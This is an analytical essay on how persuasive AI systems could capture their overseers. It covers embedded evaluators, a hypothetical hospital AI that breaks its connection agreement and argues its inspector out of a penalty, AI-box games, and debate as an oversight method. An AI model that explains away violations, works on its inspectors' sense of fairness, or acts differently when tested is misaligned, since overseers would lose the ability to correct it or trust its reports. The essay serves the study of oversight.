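An AI system can have status without a title or a salary, because people can see that it does some things better than they do. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students deferred to GPT-4.5 most when they had learned that its earlier answers were right. Such deference is mostly sensible, since a good record is a reason to listen.

Kwak was more worried about status that carries over from one field to another, as it does for the turtle hunters whose neighbours listen to them on public affairs. If a system is excellent at mathematics, overseers might be too ready to believe its explanation of why it broke a rule during a test. To measure this, researchers could tell half of a group that a system outperforms experts at one task, then have it advise everyone on an unrelated one. None of the experiments described so far did this. The closest is the one on conspiracy beliefs, where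 it made little difference whether people thought the chatbot was an AI or a human expert. People may give an AI as much standing as an expert, or the labels may have mattered little compared with the arguments.

### Writing with an opinionated model

A shared outlook seems the hardest of the three for an AI system to produce. Bank supervisors and bankers moved between the same jobs, and Dutch supervisors who had spent longer in finance identified with the industry slightly more. An AI system shares no career, school or neighbourhood with its inspector, although it can help her write her report.

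In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had people write a post about whether social media is good for society. As they wrote, some received suggestions from a language model that favoured social media, and others from one that was critical of it. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable model said social media was good for society. Answers were balanced among people who had written without an opinionated model, with 33% saying it was not good. If about as many of them said it was good, the favourable suggestions raised agreement by roughly 12 percentage points.

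Like the control group, writers who had a model's help were more positive at the start of their posts and more critical towards the end, so the model added to what they were saying without replacing it. That may make such influence harder to notice than an argument, because a surveyor knows when the builder is trying to persuade her, but a phrase she has accepted into her own paragraph looks like her own thought.

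The experiment is old and concerned a question with no agreed answer. It also measured opinions right after a single piece of writing, and many persuasive effects that researchers tracked for longer have faded. But if an inspector drafted her findings every week with the system she was inspecting, the influence would be renewed each time.

### The inspected system as a measuring instrument

Inspectors already use the systems they inspect in their own work. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, has taken no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models for its evaluations, research and engineering. That access is worth money, so a strict critic could call it a mild form of material dependence. A less familiar problem arises when the system helps measure itself.

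In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that its model, Claude, leads 26% of the company's AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists the figure among the items in a critic's case against the company. In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its own models made the ratings. An overseer would want to know the percentage because the more research an AI system does by itself, the less time people may have to check each new version.

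Banks that set their capital with their own risk models also supplied the measure by which supervisors judged them, but a bank's value-at-risk model didn't make the loans whose risk it estimated. Claude, by contrast, did part of the research, and Anthropic's models then rated who had led it, so a single flaw could affect both the research and the rating. For example, a model that tends to describe joint decisions as its own might do so in its research notes and again when rating them, and the two records would agree despite the error. A model could equally understate its role. A rating that is too high might only embarrass the company, while one that is too low could hide an approaching danger.

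METR has studied the same subject with much better access than outsiders usually get. It concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz quotes its account at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's evaluators used Anthropic's benchmark scores, internal records and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best informed on the question, met the evaluators often, collected data, did analysis and commented on the results. METR's view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information.

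This looks a lot like the afternoon when David Beim explained swaps to the New York Fed, repeated over months. The evaluators surely understood more at the end than they could have worked out alone. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they changed their minds while working closely with the company. They may have done so for the same reason as the surveyor who redoes her calculation, since METR had a great deal of data to calculate with. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't repeat the calculation.

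Closeness hasn't made METR agree with everything. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of the company's staff was weak evidence about the level of risk, partly because people are known to answer such questions inaccurately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from that summer's models had been low but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. These disagreements are decent but not conclusive evidence of independence, because both times METR took the possibility of rapid acceleration more seriously than the report did. An evaluator who had adopted the industry's belief in very fast progress would tend to disagree in that direction too.

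### Evaluators with a desk in the building

METR's evaluators now have desks at Anthropic. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and cited resident bank supervisors as a precedent. Altman quickly endorsed the idea. OpenAI said in October that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

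Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

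Those conditions make it easier to learn what a company is doing, but they are also the conditions in which a bank's resident supervisor told visitors that she was one of them. Some of the closeness existed before anyone moved in. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind (Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). METR has written that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges (2026) quotes that admission in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied. But few people can do this work, and METR has struggled to hire enough of them, so evaluators without friends in the industry may be hard to find.

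Amodei's evaluators lack some of the advantages of bank examiners. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist, points out that examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, replace its managers or close, while the evaluators can only investigate and report. She adds that examiners failed to prevent major collapses even with those powers, and that critics often accused them afterwards of being too close to the banks. (Ifeng's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026) relays her CNBC interview in Chinese.) Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, notes that large banks get teams of examiners whose members rotate. He expects six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with their reading.

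AI companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports two measures under discussion. One is to have the company's employees observe the evaluators at work. This would make it harder for staff to speak freely, as it was for the employee whom a colleague hurried away from Madoff's examiners. The other is to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would leave each evaluator with only one company's account of what is normal.

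The comparison with banks fails because an AI evaluator could side with either the developers or the system, and sympathy for one need not help the other. A bank examiner who grows fond of bankers sympathizes with the people whose decisions she is checking. An evaluator at an AI company may share a career and a social circle with the developers, but not with the system they built. Lemoine's attachment to LaMDA brought him into open conflict with Google, and the people who wanted GPT-4o back directed their protests at OpenAI.

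## What is an AI's explanation worth when it argues better than its inspectors?

An inspector's sympathy for a system, or for its arguments, does the most harm when her verdict decides what the system may do next. Suppose a group of hospitals lets an AI system run its computers under a written agreement. The system must log every command it gives, and it must not contact outside machines without permission, except for routine maintenance. If it breaks these terms, a person will have to approve each of its actions, which would slow the hospitals down too. Once a week, an inspector checks whether it has kept the agreement. (The hospitals are invented, and so are all the numbers about them below.)

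### Forty missing minutes

The inspector first has to decide what to examine. The system issues 400,000 commands a week, and she has time to read 500. If she picks them at random, most will be file backups. She would rather look where trouble is likely, and the best source of information on that is the system itself. It recommends that she skip the backups because they are routine and look at the new booking software instead. This may be excellent advice, but if she follows it, the backups will go unchecked.

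One week she finds a forty-minute gap in Sunday night's log, during which a hospital machine exchanged data with an outside server. When she asks about it, the system replies that a full disk stopped the log, and that the server belongs to a software supplier and was delivering an urgent update.

The inspector has to decide whether this anomaly is a breach. A technician can find out whether the disk was full, but not whether an urgent update counts as "routine maintenance". The people who wrote that clause weren't thinking of such a case. Both readings have sensible arguments behind them, and the system can argue for either one better than she can.

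If she finds it was a breach, she still has to decide whether to impose the penalty. The system points out that this is its first breach, that no patient records left the building, and that waiting for approvals would delay scans for sick people. All of this may be true. Because the penalty also hurts the hospitals, there will nearly always be a decent argument against imposing it.

Stricter wording would leave less to argue about. The hospitals could, for example, forbid every outside connection. But then the system would have to ask for an exception whenever a supplier released a fix for a dangerous fault, and someone would have to judge its reasons.

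### What one good explanation is worth

Before the system explains the gap, the inspector thinks there is an 80% chance that the system kept the agreement. She expects a compliant system to give her a convincing explanation 90% of the time. It sometimes fails because the truth can be messy. She expects a violator to convince her only 30% of the time, because it has to make up an explanation, and made-up explanations tend to become less convincing when she asks questions.

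Of 100 such systems, 80 are compliant, and 72 of those convince her. The other 20 are violators, and six of those convince her. So if she finds an explanation convincing, the chance that the system is compliant is 72 out of 78, or 92%. By Bayes' rule, this is

0.8 × 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3).

Then the hospitals install a system that argues much better. It convinces her 98% of the time if it is compliant and 95% of the time if it is a violator. By the same calculation, once it has convinced her, the chance that it is compliant is 0.784 ÷ 0.974, or about 80.5%. She started at 80%, so she has learned almost nothing from the better explanation.

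Only the ratio between the two rates matters. In the first case, a compliant system was three times as likely to convince her as a violator, and in the second it is 1.03 times as likely. She would need convincing explanations of about 35 unrelated anomalies from the better arguer to become as confident as one explanation made her in the first case. Even then, the explanations wouldn't be independent, since the same skill would have produced them all.

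A failure to convince her would still lower her estimate from 80% to 62%, but this would happen in fewer than three cases out of 100.

Real figures seem to lie between these two cases. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people chose the answer Claude argued for 82% of the time when it was right and 45% when it was wrong. At those rates, finding an explanation convincing would raise the inspector's estimate from 80% to about 88%. But when Jones and colleagues' students were unsure of an answer, being persuaded by GPT-4.5 was almost no evidence that the answer it argued for was right. An inspector trying to explain forty missing minutes is probably unsure too.

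### The violator's gain and the compliant system's loss

If the inspector thinks clearing a violator is nine times as bad as penalising a compliant system, she should clear a system only when she is at least 90% sure it complies. A convincing explanation from the ordinary arguer was enough to meet that threshold.

If the inspector treats the better arguer the same way, she clears 97 systems out of 100. She thinks each one is 92% likely to be compliant, so she expects seven or eight violators among them, but there are 19. A violator's chance of a penalty falls from 70% to 5%.

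She would take a long time to notice. Suppose she examines one anomaly a week, and one in ten of the violations she misses is discovered later. With the ordinary arguer she would hear of a mistake about once every three years, and with the better one about once a year. She might easily blame bad luck for two mistakes in two years.

If she does adjust, a convincing explanation leaves her at 80.5%, which is below her threshold, so she imposes the penalty. Compliant systems are worse off, because 72 of the 80 could previously clear themselves by explaining what had happened, and now none can. Further explanation wouldn't help them, since a violator could say the same thing. The hospitals also lose, because they have restricted a system that did nothing wrong.

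The problem remains even if the inspector isn't sure that the system argues so well. If she thinks it equally likely to be an ordinary arguer or a brilliant one, a convincing explanation raises her confidence that it is compliant to about 86%, which is still too low for a compliant system to clear itself.

This also weakens the reason to comply, because once an anomaly turns up, the system gets the same penalty whether or not it broke the agreement. Nobody knows how much an AI system would respond to that, but the company that trains it might well spend less on making it comply.

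The problem comes from skill at explaining away violations, not from skill at explaining the truth. If compliant systems convinced the inspector 98% of the time and violators still convinced her only 30% of the time, her confidence would reach 93%. A developer could therefore benefit from having a system that people know to be bad at defending falsehoods. But training tends to improve both skills together. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, pointed out in 2021 that it is much easier to ask people whether an explanation persuaded them than to find experts who can check whether it was correct.

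How much an inspector should discount an AI's explanation also depends on the model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of their models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Applying the same discount to every AI would therefore be too much for some systems and too little for others.

Inspectors seem more likely to discount an AI's arguments too little than too much. People may learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as an AI's, but Hackenburg and colleagues call the evidence for this weak.

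### Arguments one cannot answer

People often feel obliged to accept an argument if they can't find anything wrong with it. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find recruits with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that if someone gives you a valid argument, you should accept its conclusion, even an inconvenient one.

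Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, thinks most people are wise to lack this skill. He used to read fringe historians such as Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a drastic revision of ancient chronology. Each book seemed obviously right until he read a rebuttal, which then seemed obviously right until he read the reply. He decided that when a false argument on a subject would convince him as easily as a true one, being convinced was not evidence, and he should keep the view he started with. His experience led him to the same conclusion as the calculation with 98% and 95%.

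Alexander could fall back on what professional historians believed, but the hospital inspector has no profession to consult about whether this system contacted that server for a good reason. She falls back on her estimate of 80%, which is only as reliable as its source. If it comes from years of checked logs, she can reasonably keep it, but if it comes from earlier explanations that she also found convincing, keeping it means trusting the same arguments she has just decided to discount.

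What shook Alexander's faith in fringe history was reading several authors whose theories contradicted one another and finding them all persuasive. The inspector could do something similar by asking the system to argue that the forty minutes were a breach. If she finds this just as convincing, her reaction to the first explanation reflected the system's skill. (The result means less if the second argument is weak, because the system might have put less effort into it.)

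An inspector shouldn't give up on all arguments, however. Readers can hardly ever test claims about ancient chronology for themselves, but an inspector can check whether a disk was full on Sunday night, and she isn't doing her job if she dismisses that claim without checking it.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) is more hopeful than Alexander about what an outsider can judge. He asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, ratings from people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and how often each has been right before.

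Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener's belief. In the direct way, the listener has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. In the indirect way, she can't judge the premises, but she notices how the experts argue. If one expert has a reply to everything and the other never answers back, she may reasonably infer that the first knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

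The indirect way works badly for the hospital inspector. If the system answers every objection she raises, she can infer that it knows more about the computers than she does. She knew that already, and a violator would know just as much. Goldman infers expertise from a good performance, and truth from expertise. The second step assumes that the expert is saying what it knows. That assumption is fair for two astronomers who disagree, but the inspector is supposed to check whether it holds for the system.

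Goldman is wary of quick, polished replies even when the experts are human, because debaters and coached witnesses learn to produce them. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in court. Training an AI system on people's approval similarly rewards it for a convincing manner.

Counting supporters can also mislead. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than he is alone. The inspector might ask other copies of the same system whether the explanation is sound, but if they share the training that produced it, their agreement adds little evidence. A colleague's memo could mislead her in the same way if the colleague had also asked the system.

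A more useful idea is Goldman's distinction between esoteric statements, which only an expert can assess, and exoteric ones, which a layperson can check now or later. "The disk was full at ten past two" is exoteric for anyone who can call a technician, while "This traffic pattern is normal for the supplier's update protocol" may be esoteric. The inspector can give full weight to the statements she has checked and very little to the others, however well they fit together. She could still reach the wrong verdict if the system's explanation leaves out the damaging facts.

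She may not be able to accept honest reasoning and discount only manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) observes that in many cases there may be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and gives the selective use of facts as an example. An account of the forty minutes could be entirely true and still leave out the one fact that mattered.

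Even Goldman's tests take some expertise to apply. To see that one side has rebutted the other, a listener has to tell a rebuttal from a fluent change of subject. The system's answer about the supplier may sound like a reply to her question about the gap without being one. She can usually tell the difference when the subject is booking software, which she knows, but perhaps not when it is encryption.

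### Unfamiliar questions of right and wrong

So far the inspector has been trying to find out a fact. When she decides on a penalty, she also relies on her sense of what is fair, and an argument can affect that too.

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai compares human values to machine-learning systems. Such systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. An image classifier, for example, can mistake a panda for a gibbon after changes to the picture that are too small for a person to see. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults, and he worries that even an AI that is trying to help might accidentally corrupt those values.

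The hospital inspector learned what is fair from dealing with people. She knows how she feels about a nurse who breaks a rule once to help a patient and admits it the next morning. Suppose 600 copies of the system were running on Sunday night, and the one that contacted the server no longer exists. The system argues that penalising the other 599 would be collective punishment. The inspector has strong feelings about collective punishment, but they come from cases involving villages and school classes. It is hard to tell whether those feelings apply here, or whether the argument persuades by triggering them in a case they don't fit.

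Dai's concern also points to a weakness in the inspector's arithmetic. A convincing explanation from the better arguer leaves her 80.5% sure that the system is compliant, below the 90% she requires to clear it. She requires 90% only because she thinks clearing a violator is nine times as bad as penalizing a compliant system. If arguments about delayed scans and collective punishment persuade her that it is only four times as bad, the threshold drops to 80%. She then clears every system whose explanation convinces her, including 19 out of 20 violators. Like the judge who became less troubled by wrongful convictions, she has lowered her standard without making any mistake about the facts.

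An inspector's gut feeling offers some protection. If a chain of reasonable steps leads her to a decision that appals her, she should suspect one of the steps. But her gut feeling comes from limited experience, and in some unfamiliar cases the argument will be right. It seems best to treat each as a check on the other and to be slow to act when they disagree, which is easier if the inspection agreement doesn't set a short deadline.

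### The cost of a closed mind

An inspector worried about being out-argued could ignore explanations and penalise every system with an anomaly. Whether this does more or less harm than listening depends on how well violators argue. The table covers 100 systems, 80 of them compliant. An unfair penalty counts as one unit of harm and a cleared violator as nine.

| What the inspector does | Harm with the ordinary arguer (90% and 30%) | Harm with the better arguer (98% and 95%) |
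|---|---|---|
| Clears every system that convinces her | 62 | 173 |
| Ignores explanations and penalises every system | 80 | 80 |

Refusing to listen to the ordinary arguer is a moderate mistake, but continuing to listen to and believe the better arguer is a much worse one. How bad each mistake is depends partly on the values I made up for the harm of each kind of error. An inspector who minded unfair penalties more would set a lower threshold and lose more by refusing to listen.

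The table also leaves out the claims in an explanation that inspectors can check. If the system says that a full disk stopped the log, a technician can check the disk, and the hospitals can buy a bigger one. An explanation can therefore be useful for suggesting what to check even when it is nearly worthless as testimony. An inspector who refused to read it would have to think of checking the disk herself.

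The hospitals that employ her may also pressure her to trust the system. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay from early 2026, argues that people who distrust very capable AI systems will work more slowly than people who trust them, and will be outcompeted. The inspector's employers compete on speed even if she doesn't, so if another hospital approves its system's explanations in an hour and her review takes a week, they will ask her why.

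### Could an AI talk an overseer round?

Much of this matters less if people are hard to persuade of anything important. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered confining a dangerous AI and letting it communicate only with human gatekeepers. He thought the gatekeepers would be a weak point, because a far cleverer AI might persuade them to let it out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, tested a version of this in 2002 by playing the AI himself. His opponents felt sure that no argument could make them release it. They had to talk to him by text for at least two hours, but they could keep refusing. He won the first two games. He later played three more for larger sums, winning one and losing two. Yudkowsky has kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell whether he won with an argument that would work on a real gatekeeper or with something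 that works only in a game. In a British test in the summer of 2026, an AI agent pressed a software maintainer, who refused to go along with it.

Stories like these show that people sometimes give in and sometimes don't. The 2026 experiments measured how often, but for the easier task of persuading people who hadn't resolved beforehand to hold their position. About half of those who opposed a policy supported it after fifteen minutes with an AI. Bostrom was also writing about much more capable systems, so these results can't refute him. They do show that an AI can beat champion debaters in a text conversation without being superhuman in other ways.

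The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that people are so easily led. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that gullible listeners would have lost so much by listening that they would have stopped, and human communication could not have survived. He thinks people therefore evolved to compare a claim with what they already believe, examine the reasons for it, and keep track of who has been reliable. In his view, people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad.

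Some of the evidence fits Mercier's view well. In the policy conversations, people shifted their views mostly because of information, as he would expect of sensible listeners, and most of the effect had gone after some months. But they could hardly ever tell when the information was wrong. The defences he describes work only when people have something to check advice against, such as relevant knowledge or the results of earlier advice. The students in Jones and colleagues' study, for example, grew wary of a bad adviser only if they learned the right answers.

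Barnes also accepted part of the evolutionary argument. She didn't expect people to be easy to manipulate in a short conversation with a stranger they had no reason to trust. She would call an AI's persuasion highly competent only if people who had been warned that it might be lying and could fake videos still came away, half the time, trusting it above other sources for the next few days. None of the experiments comes close to testing this. A 13-point shift in agreement with a housing policy after a conversation doesn't show that anyone came to trust the AI above other sources.

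She was more concerned about how much time people spend with an AI. Friends and partners probably influence people more than advertisements do, and an AI companion or assistant could spend as many hours with someone as a friend does. She was thinking more of society in general than of inspectors, and guessed that persuasion as a separate threat was about a tenth as serious as the usual worries about AI systems with the wrong goals. The campaign to keep GPT-4o gives some support to her idea about companions, but the conversations in the experiments were too short to test it.

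*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* develops the same idea for people in power and says it is a mistake to think of persuasion as a sales pitch. In its main example, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI helps her recover, and she learns to listen to it. When it later tells her, falsely, that a longtime adviser is undermining her, the claim comes from her best source of advice and looks no different from the true things it has told her.

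This example assumes AI systems that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and that are trying to deceive her. But one part of it already has experimental support. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, seeing a run of answers they knew to be correct made students much more willing to accept a wrong one.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most specific prediction on the doubting side, that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, says events are already falsifying this. It cites suicides and an attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II that followed conversations with chatbots, as well as the experiment in which GPT-4 debated topics such as school uniforms.

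The debates don't test the prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about school uniforms. The deaths are much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor meant, but it is hard to know what part the chatbots played or whether a person would have had less influence. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk for the AI safety group FAR.AI, also mentions reported cases of suicide and fraud and says understanding of cause and effect is still quite immature.

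The donation experiment is a better test, since people gave up real money and gave more when an AI asked than when professional fundraisers did. But they gave up less than a pound, and it went to a children's charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test of this kind because people often give to charity willingly. Their prediction hasn't been refuted so far, mainly because nobody has tested it by asking people for a serious sacrifice, and such a test would be hard to justify.

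But their prediction could be entirely right and still not protect the hospitals. An inspector who accepts a bad explanation avoids an argument she would probably lose, stays on good terms with everyone and goes home on time, so she isn't acting against her own interest. If the system was copying patient records on Sunday night, her mistake will harm the patients rather than her.

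## Which safeguards protect an inspector's judgement?

The hospitals can't count on their inspector to see through every bad explanation, but they can decide in advance what she hears, from whom, and what happens if she can't follow it. Most ideas for doing this come from people who wanted to stop banks from capturing their supervisors, and the rest from researchers who want weak judges to be able to supervise strong AI systems.

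Kwak ends his chapter on the financial crisis with a list of proposals in which he has little confidence. Some are remedies for bribery that might also help against cultural capture. A longer ban on lobbying one's former agency could loosen the bond between supervisors and bankers, and prosecuting bankers who broke the law could make finance less prestigious. But he expects cultural capture to be harder to prevent than bribery. A bribed official would change sides for a better offer, but an official who has adopted a prestigious idea can't easily tell where she got it, and neither money nor a good argument is likely to change her mind.

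### Rules fixed before the hearing

A rule that requires no judgement leaves little to argue about. Hakenes and Schnabel therefore suggest simpler regulation, such as capital requirements that ignore risk. The simplest is a minimum leverage ratio, which is shareholders' money divided by total assets. If the minimum is 3%, a bank with assets of 1,000 needs 30 of shareholders' money, whatever risk its models estimate. Under the model-based rules, some banks' ratios fell as low as 2%, so losing 2% of their assets would have ruined them. A supervisor could have calculated this ratio from the balance sheet, and a presentation about value-at-risk would not have changed it.

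The drawback of a simple capital rule is that it can treat very different risks alike, which is why officials gave up Basel I. A leverage ratio requires as much capital for a government bond as for a mortgage to someone without a job. A bank at its limit therefore has a reason to sell the bond and make the loan, which pays more. International standards now require banks to satisfy both the leverage ratio and the model-based rules.

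The rule also has to stay fixed. The Supreme Court accepted the OCC's rule on late fees, though it acknowledged that Barbara Smiley's lawsuit seemed to have prompted the rule. An inspected party can also argue while officials are writing the rule, which is a better time to listen because the officials can take months to decide and hear from other people.

Firms can still sway an agency by argument if its duties are vague. Pagliari (2012), in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, reports that several former regulators and academics object to giving an agency many aims and leaving it to balance them. An agency with one primary duty has less discretion for a firm to influence.

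The hospitals could require one day of human approvals after any gap in the log longer than ten minutes, whatever caused it. The rule would apply even when the gap was bad luck, such as a full disk, so the penalty has to be small. But even a small penalty gives the people who run the system a reason to buy a bigger disk.

### Measurement in place of explanation

In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. The agency's inspectors wiped samples from equipment at the plant. Separated plutonium turns partly into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the separation happened. The samples indicated several separations in different years.

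Nobody had to judge whether the North Korean officials were sincere, because they could prepare an account of what the plant had done but couldn't change the rate of radioactive decay. The samples showed only that the declaration was wrong, not how much plutonium the country had. To find out, the agency asked to inspect two sites suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

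For an AI system, the equivalent would be a trace that the system can't alter. A record kept by network equipment outside its control would qualify, and so would the software supplier's own record of what it sent on Sunday night, much like the depository records that would have exposed Madoff. The hospitals' log doesn't qualify, because the system writes it.

Unlike a banker, an AI system can also be put through the same situation many times. If the hospitals keep saved copies of the system, the inspector could restore it to its state on Sunday evening, fill the disk and run it fifty times to see how often it contacts the server. The result would be strong evidence, unless the system behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

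Other questions can't be measured, such as whether an urgent update counts as routine maintenance. Developers can also spoil a measurement by training a system on it, as Wen and colleagues did when they rewarded a model for passing two simple tests, so inspectors should keep some of their checks out of training.

People also make mistakes when they measure things. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks less than 3% of the time. The 3% figure doesn't apply to three checks that all rely on the same log, because they aren't independent.

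### Opposed advocates

An inspector who hears only one account has to find its weak points herself. Someone with the same skill and access who argues the other side could find them for her.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a version of this for regulators, called tripartism. As Kwak summarises it, a campaign group gets full access to the regulatory process and the right to take action over violations itself. Competition between groups should make it harder for the industry to capture whichever one has the role. For the hospitals, a patients' association could read the same logs as the inspector and bring a case if she didn't.

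Groups that argue against industry lobbyists need money and staff. During the financial crisis, the European Parliament sponsored the creation of Finance Watch to counter the banks' lobbyists. Other authorities have set up consumer panels inside the regulator, but Pagliari notes that their small budgets and their place in the organisation limit how well they can represent consumers.

In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why two partisans may look harder for evidence than one neutral investigator. Suppose the investigator's pay can depend only on the verdict. If he finds evidence on both sides, it cancels out and the verdict is the same as if he had found nothing, so once he has evidence for one side, he has little reason to look for evidence for the other. Two advocates who are each paid for winning will both keep looking, but each will hide whatever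 hurts his own side.

An inspector working alone can do some of this herself. Kwak cites an experiment in which plaintiffs and defendants had to list the weaknesses in their own cases. This eliminated their bias towards their own side and made it easier to settle. The hospital inspector could write down the best reasons for thinking the gap was a breach before she reads the system's account of it.

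### One adviser or two

AI researchers have tested opposed advocates by comparing two set-ups. In consultancy, a judge questions one adviser, who is assigned to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. In debate, two advisers defend opposite answers.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human advisers, many from New York University's debate team. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read, but advisers could show them short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, although the debates were about a third shorter.

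In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilful consultant would obscure it better. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had missed an argument or a piece of evidence, which a more skilful debater would do less often. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy.

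In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI advisers and similar stories, and found a clear advantage for debate. They also varied the advisers' skill, for example by having a model write up to 16 drafts and choosing the most persuasive. More persuasive consultants made AI judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate.

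Debate may have helped these judges mainly by showing them more of the story, which they couldn't see for themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, where most judges had the same information as the advisers. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over having the judge answer without advice. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong.

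All of those models are now old. Two later studies with human judges used questions about which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with GPT-4o as the adviser. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and questions about little-known technologies such as mirror life. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

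| Study | Judges | Accuracy without advice | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61% and 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51% and 41% | 49% | 58% |

(Where the third column has two figures, the first is for the people who went on to consultancy and the second for those who went on to debate.)

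Debate came out ahead in every row, but the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The people who read debates in that row began at 41%, so answering at random the second time would have raised them to about 50%. They reached 58%, so about eight points of the gain can be credited to the debate.

Consultancy is also an easy set-up to beat, because its consultant is wrong half the time and real systems aren't. Judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong, calculated from the session counts that Rahman and colleagues give. At those rates, judges would be as accurate as they were with debate if the consultant were right 70% of the time, and more accurate, at about 79%, if it were right 90% of the time.

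For everyday questions, people may do better to listen to one good adviser than to hear a debate, because an opponent will sometimes talk them out of a correct answer. But an inspector's job is to catch the cases in which the system is wrong. In those cases, 37% of judges got the right answer after hearing a single consultant, compared with 70% after a debate. Of the judges who began with the right answer and heard a consultant argue for the wrong one, only 49.3% kept their answer.

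Debate may also help less as the gap in ability between judge and system grows. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight game. They found that debate did best at a given gap, but every kind succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

### When nobody can find the flaw

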